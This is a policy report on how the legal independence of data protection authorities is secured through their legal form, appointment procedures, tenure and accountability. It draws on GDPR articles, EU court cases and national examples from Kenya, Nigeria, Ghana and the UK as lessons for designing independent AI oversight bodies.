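# Keeping AI oversight bodies independent: appointment, tenure and funding lessons from data protection authorities

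## What data protection authorities do and what independence means for them

A data protection authority (DPA) is a public body that supervises and enforces a country's data protection law, which governs how companies and public offices may collect, use and share information about identifiable people. Examples include France's CNIL and South Africa's Information Regulator. Sweden passed the first such national law in 1973, and Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counted 172 countries with one by March 2025. Abdulrauf, in *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa*, found that 36 African countries had a data protection law but only about 16 had an institution to enforce it.

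The Global Privacy Assembly's *Policy Strategy Working Group 1* (2021), a committee of the worldwide forum of DPAs, compared ten international data protection frameworks. Nine require states to set up an authority, and eight explicitly require that authority to be independent or impartial. The hard part is turning that requirement into rules about who appoints the authority's head, how long the head serves, and who funds the authority. Governments that set up bodies to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) now have to write the same kinds of rules.

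The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists 22 tasks for a DPA, as shown in CNPD's *Chapter VI*, the online copy published by Luxembourg's DPA. A DPA must handle complaints from the public free of charge, conduct investigations, and advise parliament and government on legislation. It can demand any information it needs from a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data), carry out audits, and enter premises to access equipment. When it finds a breach, it can impose measures ranging from a reprimand to a fine or a permanent ban on the processing.

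A DPA supervises public and private bodies, but it does not supervise courts in their judicial work. The GDPR also doesn't cover processing for national security, because this lies outside EU law, as Šinkūnienė, Oleksiuk and Shevchuk (2021) point out in *Analysis of the European Models of the Independent Oversight Authority*.

### Why a DPA needs protection from two sides

A data protection authority (DPA) has to be able to rule against both firms and the government, and both can put pressure on it. Firms can lobby it, sue it and hire away its staff. In most countries the government funds the DPA, and it often helps choose the DPA's head. The government also keeps the tax, health and police records that the DPA inspects.

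In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU's highest court reasoned that a government may not be neutral even when the DPA investigates a private company, because it may be the company's business partner, want the company's data for taxation or policing, or favour a firm that matters to the local economy. A favoured firm with no direct influence over the DPA can still work through a ministry that has some. A rule that keeps regulated firms at a distance but leaves the ministry in charge therefore protects against only part of the firms' influence.

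The Global Privacy Assembly also concluded that an authority that applies the law to governments and private organisations needs "some degree of independence from them all". The Assembly's members are DPAs and have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who puts it forward.

### How the requirement grew

The first international texts on data protection, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1980 and the Council of Europe in 1981, did not provide for a supervisory authority. Joinet (1990), in *Revised version of the guidelines for the regulation of computerized personal data*, drafted a principle for the United Nations under which every country would designate an authority with guarantees of impartiality, technical competence and independence from the "persons or agencies" that process data. Member states adopted the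 revised text the same year in the UN General Assembly's *Guidelines for the Regulation of Computerized Personnel Data Files* (1990), a non-binding resolution that asked governments to take it into account.

Joinet's wording covers a ministry that keeps files on citizens, but it is much less clear that the wording covers a finance ministry that sets the DPA's budget or a minister who can dismiss the authority's head.

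The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive bound its member states and used stronger wording, requiring authorities to act "with complete independence". It also gave them powers to investigate and intervene, and let the people and firms concerned challenge their decisions in court. The directive did not define "complete independence" or set rules on appointment, tenure or funding. Judges filled some of these gaps in cases against Germany, Austria and Hungary, and in 2016 EU legislators put much more detail into the GDPR.

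African states took up the requirement in the Malabo Convention, which the African Union (2014) adopted. Article 11 obliges each party to establish "an independent administrative authority", whose members may not sit in government, work as business executives or own shares in information and communication technology companies. Members also have immunity for opinions they express in their work and may not receive instructions from any other authority, and states undertake to provide the necessary staff and money. Abdulrauf writes that the convention goes no further than requiring an independent authority and restricting who may be a member, but these provisions do go further. The convention has no rules on who appoints the members, how long they serve or when a government may remove them.

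Its legal reach is also limited. According to the African Union's July 2024 status list, 16 of 55 countries had ratified it (African Union, 2024). Nigeria and South Africa had signed it but not ratified it, and Kenya had not signed it, so DPAs in all three depended on national law for their protection.

### GDPR Articles 51 to 54 in plain words

The rules on independence are in four articles of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

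**Article 51** deals with the authority's existence.

- (1) Every member state must have at least one independent public authority to monitor the application of the GDPR. Its purpose is to protect people's rights and also to let personal data move freely within the EU.
- (2) The authorities must apply the law consistently, and cooperate with each other and with the European Commission to that end.
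- (3) A state with several authorities, as a federation may have, must choose one to represent them all on the European Data Protection Board, where the national DPAs meet, and must make sure the others follow the common procedures.
- (4) States had until 25 May 2018 to notify the Commission of the national laws they passed under this chapter, and must report later changes without delay.

**Article 52** spells out what independence consists of.

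- (1) The authority acts with complete independence, the 1995 phrase again.
- (2) Its members stay free from outside influence, direct or indirect, and neither seek nor take instructions from anybody. The word "seek" matters: a head who rings the minister for guidance before each big decision is in breach even if the minister never rings first.
- (3) Members do nothing incompatible with their duties and hold no incompatible job during their term, paid or unpaid.
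- (4) The state provides the people, money, technology and premises that the authority needs to work effectively.
- (5) The authority chooses its own staff, who take direction only from its members.
- (6) The state may audit the authority's finances, but not in a way that affects its independence. The authority has a separate, public annual budget, which may form part of the state budget.

**Article 53** concerns the members, meaning the commissioner or the people on the board.

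- (1) Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent appointing body may choose them, provided the procedure is transparent.
- (2) Members must have the qualifications, experience and skills for the work, particularly in data protection.
- (3) Their duties end when the term expires, or when they resign or reach compulsory retirement.
- (4) A state may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct, or if the member no longer meets the conditions for doing the job.

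**Article 54** lists what each state must settle in its own law.

- (1)(a) It must establish the authority,
- (b) fix the qualifications for membership,
- (c) lay down the appointment procedure,
- (d) set a term of at least four years, with an exception for some of the first appointments after 24 May 2016, which could be shorter so that members' terms would not all end together,
- (e) decide whether and how often members can serve again,
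- (f) and regulate the duties of members and staff, including which jobs and benefits are off limits during and after their time in office.
- (2) Members and staff must keep professional secrets, also after they leave.

These rules are detailed by international standards, but they still leave a good deal out. They allow a government acting alone to appoint the head of a DPA, and they include no formula for how much funding is enough. They don't define "serious misconduct"; Abdulrauf finds the same vagueness in the Kenyan statute and expects courts to resolve it. The four articles also set no deadline for naming a successor when a term ends. Article 54 largely lists matters for national parliaments to decide, so two countries can both comply with the GDPR and protect their DPAs to quite different degrees.

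### Greenleaf's attributes and the choices they imply

Before the GDPR, Graham Greenleaf, a scholar who tracks the number of privacy laws, reviewed how international sources, especially resolutions of DPA networks, defined independence. Abdulrauf reproduces his findings as five common attributes and seven less common ones (the Global Privacy Assembly refers to thirteen in all). The table groups the twelve by the choices a statute's drafter must make and shows the GDPR's rules alongside them.

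| Choice | Greenleaf's common attributes | Greenleaf's less common attributes | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Legislation, not an executive order, establishes the DPA; it investigates and reports without direction or permission from any political or government authority | None | Arts 51(1), 52(1)–(2), 54(1)(a) |
| Appointment | None | The legislature appoints, not the executive; members need positive qualifications; people from backgrounds that could cause a conflict of interest are ineligible | Arts 53(1)–(2), 54(1)(b)–(c) |
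| Tenure | Fixed, full-time term; removal only for defined reasons and with procedural safeguards | Immunity from personal lawsuits over official work | Arts 53(3)–(4), 54(1)(d)–(e) |
| Money | None | Someone other than the executive determines the DPA's resources | Art. 52(4), (6) |
| Staff and outside jobs | None | Commissioners hold no other post at the same time | Arts 52(3), (5), 54(1)(f), 54(2) |
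| Accountability | Power and duty to report directly to parliament, the public or both | Parties can appeal against decisions to a court | Arts 52(6), 58(4), 59 |

The list of independence factors includes accountability, such as a right to appeal the DPA's decisions. Greenleaf argues, in a view the Global Privacy Assembly adopts, that the effect of this right on independence depends on who hears the appeal. A DPA is less independent if a political body can reverse its decisions. A court can also overturn them, but by checking whether the DPA weighed the proper considerations and followed a fair procedure, it makes it harder for anyone to push the DPA into an improper decision.

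As the gaps in the second column show, none of the five common attributes concerns who appoints the head or who sets the budget, the two powers a government would find most useful for influencing an authority. None of the twelve attributes covers who hires the staff, although the GDPR does.

The Assembly's own comparison differs somewhat from Greenleaf's. Seven of its ten frameworks call for adequate resources and seven for judicial oversight. Only four mention the method of appointment, three the conditions for removal, and two each the term of office, control of the budget and the hiring of staff. The results differ partly because Greenleaf drew heavily on resolutions that DPAs passed about themselves, while the Assembly counted clauses in international frameworks, most of which governments negotiated. The Assembly suggests that drafters may have thought the rarer clauses unimportant, or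 already implied by a general demand for independence, but it did not investigate which explanation is right. Neither count shows which rules work, since a rule may be common because it protects regulators or because governments give up little by adopting it.

### Formal independence and independence in practice

Formal independence is legal protection from outside control. Independence in practice means that the body decides against the interests of those who appoint it, fund it or are regulated by it when the evidence points that way. Independence in practice is harder to observe, because a DPA that never fines a ministry may be timid, or the ministry may be obeying the law.

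Article 52 of the GDPR entitles every DPA in the EU to the resources it needs. Between June 2022 and June 2023, FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, held 70 interviews with staff of the DPAs in all 27 member states. Some of them nevertheless said that their authority lacked the resources to open investigations on its own initiative. The GDPR obliges DPAs to deal with every complaint, and complaints had multiplied and took up their staff's time. This limited what the authorities could investigate, even without an instruction from a minister. An authority that can only react to complaints will tend to miss what the public cannot notice, including much of what the state does with its databases.

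These officials were describing their own budgets, so their accounts may be self-interested. Still, FRA had reported the same shortage in 2010 and 2014, and Šinkūnienė and colleagues similarly concluded from a survey of European DPAs that legal independence is not enough without resources and control over the authority's own organisation. Abdulrauf agrees that thorough provisions do not produce independence by themselves, but defends them as a critical first step, particularly in African countries. That seems right, since someone drafting a law can only write formal rules. It is therefore useful to ask which rules tend to protect independence when an authority comes under pressure.

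### What this has to do with AI

An AI oversight body is a public body responsible for supervising, testing or auditing AI systems or their developers. The most demanding form of this work is auditing an advanced AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user break into computer networks, and check whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. They would also examine how well the company guards the model against theft, how it uses unreleased models internally, and whether staff follow its published safety policies. Most of the evidence is on the company's own machines, so auditors need legal powers to access it, the expertise to understand it, and the freedom to report unwelcome results.

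DPAs have worked under similar conditions, though the comparison has its limits. Their subject is technical, and several officials told FRA that they struggled to compete with private employers for legal and technical experts. They regulate some of the largest technology companies in the world. They also regulate the state that funds them. An AI oversight body would do the same, because governments buy and use AI systems, and governments often want their domestic developers to succeed. Many DPAs are also young. South Africa passed its data protection act in 2013 and Kenya in 2019, so their regulators had to establish themselves against firms and ministries that were already powerful, as a new AI oversight body would. Some European DPAs may take on part of AI oversight themselves. Officials whom FRA interviewed before the EU adopted its AI Act expected it to bring them new supervisory duties.

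## Deciding where the body sits and to whom it answers

An oversight body's place within the state determines who can lawfully tell it what to do. If the body is part of a ministry, for example, the minister may be able to stop an investigation into the tax office with a telephone call. A minister who wants to stop a body that has its own statute may have to persuade parliament to change the law, which takes longer and happens in public.

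| Legal form | Examples | Who can give it orders | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of a ministry, executive agency or other regulator | Uganda, Zimbabwe, Nigeria before 2023 | The host's managers, and any minister with power over the host | Instructions down the hierarchy, or powers in the host's own statute |
| Statutory body open to ministerial directions | Ghana | The minister, on matters of policy | A clause in the body's statute |
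| Separate statutory body | Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria since 2023 | Nobody in government, as far as cases are concerned | Parliament would have to amend the statute |
| Constitutional body | South Africa's "institutions supporting democracy" | Nobody in government | Parliament would have to amend the constitution |

### Inside another agency

Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act 2019 places the Personal Data Protection Office inside the National Information Technology Authority, a government agency that also runs much of the state's computer infrastructure. An investigator examining a government database may therefore be checking the work of colleagues. Abdulrauf found nothing in the Act about independence. The Act also leaves many of the director's conditions of service to the letter of appointment, which could set almost any terms.

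Zimbabwe made its telecommunications regulator, POTRAZ, the data protection authority, so any power a minister has over POTRAZ as a telecoms regulator extends to its data protection work. Abdulrauf points out that, oddly, Zimbabwean law requires companies to appoint data protection officers who work "in an independent manner" but doesn't require the same of the authority that supervises them.

Governments have understandable reasons for housing an oversight body inside an existing institution. The host already has offices, lawyers and a payroll, and a small country may not find enough specialists for a separate body. But this arrangement also exposes the oversight body to the influence of the host's interests and the host's superiors.

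### Nigeria's move from NITDA to the Bureau to the Commission

Nigeria had three arrangements for overseeing data protection in under five years. In January 2019 the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), an agency under the communications ministry, issued the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation. Parliament had not yet passed a data protection law, so NITDA relied on general powers in its founding Act of 2007. NITDA both issued and enforced the rules, although its main task was to develop the country's information technology sector.

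In February 2022 President Muhammadu Buhari approved a separate Nigeria Data Protection Bureau, which took over enforcement from NITDA. The Bureau had no statute of its own, so a president could also have closed it without legislation. It would have failed Greenleaf's test of establishment by legislation.

President Bola Tinubu signed the Nigeria Data Protection Act in June 2023. It replaced the Bureau with the Nigeria Data Protection Commission and declared the Commission independent in performing its functions. Transitional provisions kept the earlier rules in force. Vincent Olatunji, a former NITDA director, led the Bureau and then the Commission.

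The people hardly changed between the second and third steps, but a president now needs parliament to abolish the body. The Bureau was a weak institutional form, but it let Nigeria build up staff and experience before the Act passed. A government in a hurry could defend a similar interim body if it also committed to a date for the statute.

### Ministerial directions and separate statutes

Ghana's Data Protection Commission has had its own statute since 2012, but section 10 lets the minister give its board directives on policy. Abdulrauf calls this provision disturbing and notes that the Act never mentions independence. The communications ministry also has a representative on the board, so it can express its views without issuing a directive.

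Directions on policy are hard to separate from directions on individual cases. A direction to give state identity programmes low priority for the next three years sounds like policy, but it would have the same effect on an investigation of a national identity database as a direction to drop it. A legislature that wants ministers to have some say over priorities could at least require them to put directions in writing, publish them at once and leave out any reference to a particular case or organisation. However, a general direction could still protect the government's own databases.

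A short statutory provision can prohibit outside control of a regulator. Mauritius's 2017 Act requires the data protection office to act "with complete independence and impartiality" and forbids anyone else to control or direct it. Kenya's Act requires the Data Commissioner to act independently, and South Africa's makes the Information Regulator "subject only to the Constitution and to the law" and accountable to the National Assembly.

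South Africa's Act still requires the Regulator and its members to deal with ministers on some matters. A full-time member needs the justice minister's written consent to do other paid work, and the Regulator must consult the finance minister when it appoints staff. Neither rule lets a minister decide a case, but both give the Regulator a reason to stay on good terms with people it may have to investigate.

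A constitution can offer stronger protection. Chapter 9 of South Africa's constitution lists several independent institutions, and changing that chapter requires the support of two thirds of the National Assembly. The Information Regulator is not among them, so an ordinary majority could rewrite its statute. But Mexico amended its constitution to abolish its data protection authority, so constitutional status does not guarantee a body's survival.

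The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and one of its founding treaties both require an independent authority to supervise data protection. Neither protects a particular body, so a member state can merge, rename or reorganise its DPA. But it can't do without independent supervision unless all member states agree to change the treaties.

### Why a risk of influence was enough in Germany

In two of its judgments on "complete independence", the EU's highest court examined how closely a government may supervise a DPA. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the European Commission challenged an arrangement used in every German federal state. The authorities that supervised public bodies answered only to their state parliaments, but those that supervised private firms were under "state scrutiny", which let the state government, or an office under it, influence their decisions or cancel and replace them.

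Germany argued that the data protection authorities had to be independent only of the firms they supervised. It described state scrutiny as a check within the administration, carried out by officials who had to pursue the same legal aims as the authorities.

Mazák (2009), the Court's legal adviser in the case, rejected Germany's narrow definition of independence in *Opinion of Advocate General Mazák* but still recommended that Germany win. He thought that a DPA also needed independence from the rest of the executive, but only as much as its work required. He saw the scrutiny as a check that the DPA's work was rational, lawful and proportionate, which helped the system to function. The Commission had the burden of proof, and it had shown neither a failure of the system nor a pattern of abuse.

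The Court of Justice of the European Communities disagreed and reached its result in several steps:

1. The Court gave the undefined words "complete independence" their usual meaning: a body acts freely, without instructions or pressure. The word "complete" ruled out indirect influence as well as direct influence, whoever exercised it.
2. The purpose of independence was to protect the people affected by the DPA's decisions, not to give the authority or its staff a special status. A DPA has to strike a fair balance between privacy and the free movement of data, and it needs to be objective to do so.
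3. EU law forbade the European Data Protection Supervisor, the DPA for the EU's own institutions, to seek or take instructions. The Court read the directive in the same way because both laws rested on the same concept.
4. State scrutiny made influence possible. The Court accepted that Germany only wanted to ensure that the DPAs obeyed the law, but the scrutinising offices were under governments that might have their own interest in a case.

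The "mere risk" of political influence was therefore enough, and the Court gave two reasons. An authority that knows how its overseers tend to decide may adjust its decisions in advance, which the Court called "prior compliance". The authority must also remain above any suspicion of partiality so that the public can trust it.

Mazák had a point about the evidence, because the Court did not identify any decision that a Land's government had distorted. But a DPA that adjusts its decisions in advance to suit the government leaves no instruction to find, so requiring proof of interference would mostly catch careless ministers. The Court's test is better for drafting a statute, because the drafter has to remove opportunities for interference before anyone uses them. The judgment is very weak evidence, though, of how much harm state scrutiny did in practice.

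The Commission won the case, but in April 2011, more than a year later, it still had to formally ask Germany to comply (Dissent, 2011, *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*).

### Why a ban on instructions was not enough in Austria

Unlike Germany's law, Austria's already made the six members of its Data Protection Commission (DSK) independent and "not bound by instructions of any kind". The European Commission nevertheless challenged three links between the DSK and the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, which the DSK also supervised. A federal official, the "managing member", ran the DSK's daily business, Chancellery officials staffed its office, and the Chancellor had a right to information about all aspects of its work at any time.

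Austria answered each point. It argued that the managing member didn't have to come from the Chancellery, and that the DSK's own internal rules gave the position to a federal official. It said the staff took instructions only from the DSK's chairman and managing member. It also argued that the right to information connected an autonomous body with parliament and gave the Chancellor no influence over decisions. Germany joined the case on Austria's side and argued that even judges could be subject to limited supervision and still be independent.

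The EU Court of Justice rejected all of these arguments in *Commission v Austria* (2012). It called the ban on instructions essential but insufficient, because the managing member's superior in the civil service could still assess his work and promote him, which might encourage "prior compliance". The Court also rejected the defence that the DSK had chosen the arrangement itself, because the state was responsible for passing laws that guaranteed independence. In practice, the managing member had always been a Chancellery official.

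The reasoning about staff is the most useful part for anyone designing an oversight body. The DSK's members were part-time and had other jobs, so they depended heavily on the staff who prepared the files. Staff who belonged to a department the DSK supervised could influence its decisions even if they obeyed every order from its chairman.

The Court objected to the Chancellor's right to information because the right covered everything and had no conditions, but it did not reject reporting as such. It also allowed a state to place the DPA's funding under a ministry's budget heading, as long as the arrangement left the DPA independent. The GDPR later required a separate, public budget.

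### The democratic objection

Germany had also objected, more fundamentally, that independence weakens democratic accountability. In a democracy, voters elect a parliament, parliament holds the government to account, and the government instructs the administration. A data protection authority can penalise companies, but if no minister can correct its mistakes, no minister has to answer for them in parliament.

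The Court replied that democracy doesn't require every public body to be inside that chain of command. Germany already had independent administrative authorities, and such bodies must obey the law and accept review by the courts. The Court called a complete absence of parliamentary influence "inconceivable", but listed other ways of exercising that influence. Parliament or the government may appoint a DPA's management, and legislators define its powers and can require it to report to parliament.

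Critics were not satisfied. SCL's *The Independence Illusion* compares DPAs with judges. If an independent judge slept through a hearing, it argues, the public would expect someone, probably from the state, to intervene. It agrees with Mazák that a democratic society must check whether a DPA acts lawfully and proportionately.

The example supports a disciplinary procedure more strongly than it supports state scrutiny, because the German governments could replace an official's decision as well as discipline the official for negligence. A state can let an independent tribunal deal with misconduct and an appeal court deal with unlawful decisions, without involving a minister in either.

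The objection is still partly right. A DPA can stay within the law and still use its time badly, for instance by pursuing small shops while ignoring hospitals. The courts may not correct this, and parliament can only criticise the DPA, change the law or wait for the next appointment. A country that chooses an independent body accepts some poor but lawful decisions in order to keep ministers out of cases.

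### One commissioner or a board

A legislature also has to decide whether the body's powers belong to one person or to several. A single commissioner can decide quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. But a government that wants a compliant authority needs to find only one compliant person, and illness, scandal or a delayed appointment affects the whole body.

In 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had to investigate the person who held all of its statutory powers. The ICO was a "corporation sole", a legal person consisting of one office-holder, so those powers belonged to the commissioner, John Edwards. In February it commissioned an outside investigation into concerns about his conduct. He had temporarily lost his responsibilities by 10 June (Scroxton, *ICO strips commissioner Edwards of responsibilities in HR inquiry*, 2026), and he resigned on 19 June (Civil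 Service World, *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'*, 2026).

Before these events, Parliament had decided to abolish the office through the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025). The new Information Commission took over on 30 September 2026. *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, describes a body whose executive and non-executive members are collectively responsible for decisions. The Commission started with seven non-executives and an interim chief executive, Paul Arnold, but no permanent chair.

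In the House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision)* (2026), the government's spokesman argued that spreading responsibilities across a board would ensure greater independence. This argument has some merit, since a minister who wants a particular result now has to influence a majority of the board. The campaigners at the Open Rights Group focused instead on who would control the new structure. Their *DUA Bill* supported amendments by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones that would have removed the minister's involvement in the Commission's functions.

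The first board gives some support to both sides. *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (Markson, 2026) reported that one member, Scott McPherson, was previously a director general in four government departments. That experience could help the Commission understand Whitehall, but could also make the board more sympathetic to it. Privacy Laws & Business' *IC Board members named as part of broader data policy planning* noted that the new members had varied experience, but none in data protection law, and would serve three-year terms. If all seven serve full terms, their terms will end at about the same time, and one government could then replace the entire non-executive side. Staggered terms would avoid this.

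A 2024 proposal would have replaced Kenya's single Data Commissioner with three commissioners. A government would then need two compliant members to control a vote. Three full-time commissioners could also divide the work and get to know the files well, which a large part-time board may not do. But one vacancy would leave two people who could block each other, so a law for such a small body needs a tie-breaking rule and a quick way to fill empty seats.

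The Austrian case shows that having several members does not by itself make a body independent. Professional bodies, the regions and the Supreme Court's president put forward five of the DSK's six members, yet the government could still influence it through the official who ran the office. A part-time board that depends on its chief executive for information can be open to the same influence. A board seems the better choice for a body with wide powers, but only if its members' terms are staggered, several of them know the subject, and the chief executive is independent of the ministry.

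### Accountability without direction

A body that takes no orders can still be required to explain its decisions. Courts review a data protection authority's decisions one at a time, when a company or complainant appeals, and rule on whether the authority acted lawfully. They do this in public and give reasons after the authority has decided, whereas a minister with a power of scrutiny could act in private before it decides.

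Auditors look at how the body spent its money. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the UK's Information Commissioner had to send annual accounts to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the state's chief auditor, who had to examine, certify and report on them. The minister could direct the form of the accounts, but this gave the minister no power over the cases the Commissioner had spent the money on. An auditor can also check whether investigations take too long without compromising the body's independence, provided the auditor samples closed cases and does not advise on open ones.

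Parliaments can demand an annual report, question the head in public and change the law for all future cases. The law should state clearly who has these powers. The legal scholar Alex Makulilo, whom Abdulrauf quotes, criticised the Mauritian Act because it requires an annual report to the National Assembly but doesn't make clear who the commissioner answers to. He thought this could weaken the commissioner's security in office and the authority's independence. A minister can more easily claim the right to question the commissioner if the law doesn't say who has it.

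Parliamentary questions can also put pressure on a DPA. A committee may reasonably ask why the DPA rarely investigates the police. But if committee members demand a particular result in an open investigation of a local employer, they are interfering as the German governments could, without the legal authority those governments had.

### The 2026 review of the UK Information Commission

A review ordered by a minister is harder to classify, and the UK began one eight weeks after the Information Commission opened. The investigation into Edwards had upheld multiple allegations, but it covered only his conduct, not the organisation. On 8 July 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology minister, told a parliamentary committee that a wider review would take place.

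Responsibility for the review then changed repeatedly. The ICO had announced its own "lessons learned" exercise. The day after Kendall's announcement, it said it would commission the review jointly with her department (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK privacy watchdog says review will be commissioned with tech ministry*). The government then abolished that department, and the review passed to DCMS, as *Review of UK data protection regulator handed to govt's culture department* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 29 July. On 26 November the DCMS minister, Lisa Nandy, appointed Karon Monaghan KC, an employment and equality barrister, to lead it.

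*Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* (Nandy, 2026) sets out the review's terms, which DCMS drew up in consultation with the Commission's board, according to its *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (DCMS, 2026). Monaghan will examine the Commission's culture, how it handles concerns that staff raise, how its leadership and governance work in practice, and its relationship with DCMS. She will not reopen the earlier investigation or make findings about named individuals. Staff take part voluntarily, and she decides how to consult them. Her report is due in the first quarter of 2027, and Nandy has promised to publish it and give it to Parliament.

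Several of these terms protect the Commission. The reviewer works independently of both organisations, and the review covers how the Commission treats its staff and governs itself, not how it decides cases. Staff also have some protection, because the Commission won't use confidentiality agreements to stop them giving evidence, according to Business Quarter's *Information watchdog lifts NDA barriers to review* (2026).

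The weak point is that DCMS appointed the reviewer, who will assess DCMS's own relationship with the regulator. DCMS is the Commission's "sponsor", the department responsible for dealing with it, and must itself obey data protection law, as all departments must. But if the Commission had run the review, it would have been investigating itself after a scandal. The staff union PCS wanted the minister and Parliament to commission and oversee the review, with the regulator only helping to organise it. In *Discrimination, harassment and bullying at the ICO*, PCS also demanded that neither the ICO's executives nor DCMS be able to restrict the reviewer, and complained that the draft terms were too narrow.

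Joint control has a precedent in the 2025 review of the statistics regulator, which a steering group from the Cabinet Office and the regulator's own board oversaw under terms published by the UK Statistics Authority. Joint control stops either side from running the review alone, but it gives both a chance to soften the findings. In the Commission's case, a parliamentary committee would have been better placed to appoint the reviewer, because it neither sponsors the Commission nor manages its staff.

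In a review of a regulator, private direction from the sponsoring department would undermine the published terms of reference, and nobody outside could tell whether it had affected the result. The Institute for Government (2025), a British think tank, recommends that ministers get the terms of reference right and also give reviewers "clear direction" through private discussions or correspondence. That advice suits an ordinary government review, of rail fares for example, where private direction may prevent misunderstandings.

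The review would also put pressure on the Commission if DCMS used it to ask about open investigations, or made funding or reappointments depend on the board accepting the recommendations. This is a practical risk because DCMS runs the recruitment of the chair, as ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026) shows, and the Commission still had only an interim chief executive when the review began. People who hope for a permanent post have a reason to please the department that may influence their chances.

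After the review is published, the Commission could report to Parliament each year on how it handles complaints from its staff, which would be ordinary accountability. But if the review led to a standing right for DCMS to ask about anything the Commission was working on, the department would gain the power that Austria's Chancellor had to give up.

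## Choosing the head

A government that may not give a regulator orders can still choose a head who will do what it wants without being told. EU law makes this possible for data protection authorities by letting a government appoint their heads.

An appointment usually has five stages: advertising the post, drawing up a shortlist, nominating one person, approving the nomination and swearing in the new head. The early stages offer the most influence over the choice, because a parliament that votes on a single nominee can reject that person but can't choose a better one. Anyone who controls a stage can also delay it, which gives them further power once the previous head's term has expired.

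### Kenya's 2026 appointment

Kenya divides the appointment of its Data Commissioner among three institutions. The Public Service Commission, a constitutional body that recruits public servants, runs the competition. The President nominates a candidate, and the National Assembly approves or rejects the nominee. Kenya used the procedure again in 2026 because its first Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, was finishing the single six-year term the law allows.

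On 26 August, the Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM reported the Public Service Commission's search for a head (*Kenya*, 2026). On 9 November, allAfrica reported President William Ruto's choice (*Kenya*, 2026), and on 2 December, Capital FM reported that parliament had approved it (*Kenya*, 2026).

| Stage | Kenya in 2026 | Who could steer or block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Search reported on 26 August | The PSC, through its timing; parliament had fixed the minimum qualifications |
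| Shortlisting | 152 applicants, 13 on the shortlist, interviews on 5 October | The PSC |
| Nomination | Lydia Chelagat Sitienei, reported on 9 November | The President |
| Approval | Reported on 2 December | The National Assembly, which could only accept or reject her |
| Swearing-in | Still to come on 2 December | The President, who makes the formal appointment |

The PSC made by far the largest cut. Capital FM's *MCK boss among 13 shortlisted for Data Commissioner role* (2026) printed ten of the 13 names six days before the interviews, which gave anyone with damaging information about a candidate a little time to come forward. Applicants needed a degree in law, data science, information technology or a related field, plus a master's degree and ten years' relevant experience. These requirements keep out loyalists only if they are unqualified.

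The President's freedom to choose depends on how many names the Public Service Commission (PSC) sends. If it sends one, the PSC has in effect chosen the commissioner. Kenya's Data Protection Act requires it to send three, in order of merit, which lets a President pass over the best candidate for the third best. The report allAfrica carried mentions the PSC's "recommendation" but gives neither the number of names nor Sitienei's rank. A statute could require the PSC to publish its ranking on the day it goes to the President, and require the President to explain any departure from it.

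Sitienei came from the Communications Authority, Kenya's telecoms regulator, where she was director of legal services (Njaaga, *Ruto nominates Lydia Chelagat as new Data Commissioner*). She knows how a regulator works. But the Data Commissioner inspects public as well as private institutions, so she may have to deal with her former employer, perhaps on matters where she gave it legal advice.

A nominee for data commissioner promised tougher enforcement and public awareness campaigns and proposed camera-free zones in churches before parliament approved her, according to Kihaki, in *Data Commissioner nominee pledges tougher privacy enforcement, proposes camera-free church zones*. Members of parliament can learn from such plans what a nominee wants to do, but to test her independence they would have to ask other questions, such as which government databases she would inspect first, what she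 would do if a minister called about an open case, and which files she would leave to a colleague.

The process also finished late. Kassait took up the post in November 2020, and the report of 9 November 2026 described her tenure as over. Sitienei had not yet taken office when news of the approval came on 2 December. Kenya therefore had no commissioner serving within a term for some weeks, and the reports do not name an acting commissioner.

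A gap of a few weeks may do little harm, but the Act makes one likely because it requires the PSC to start recruiting when a vacancy arises. The PSC started almost three months early and still finished late. A better rule would require the search to start at least six months before the term ends and state who signs decisions if the new head has not been appointed in time. Otherwise, a company fined during the gap has an obvious ground of appeal.

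The final, formal appointment can also be used to block a candidate, even when it seems ceremonial. In 2021 Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, refused to appoint six judges whom the judicial selection body had recommended two years earlier. They took office only after William Ruto succeeded him. A statute can prevent this by making the appointment take effect a fixed number of days after parliament's vote.

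### Appointment by a president or by parliament

Ghana leaves much more to the President, who appoints the executive director of the Data Protection Commission under the 2012 Act without a vote in parliament. The Act refers to an article of the constitution under which the President acts on the advice of the body's governing board, which consults the Public Services Commission. The President also appoints that board, which makes its advice a weaker check.

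Nigeria's 2023 Act likewise has the President appoint the National Commissioner, who runs the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. Vincent Olatunji, who headed the interim Bureau, stayed on when it became the Commission, so much of the selection had already happened. Appointing the head of an interim body can thus settle who will lead the permanent one before parliament has set any rules for the choice. A government that sets up a temporary AI oversight body could avoid this by requiring an open competition for the permanent head once the statute comes into force.

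Under South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, a committee with members from the parties in the National Assembly nominates the five members of the Information Regulator, including its chair. The Assembly then approves them by a majority of all its members, and the President appoints them on its recommendation. The opposition can at least question candidates in the committee.

How much protection the appointment rule gives depends on election results. While the African National Congress held a majority in the Assembly, it could win the vote for any candidate on its own. Since losing that majority in 2024, it has needed votes from other parties, although the rule has not changed.

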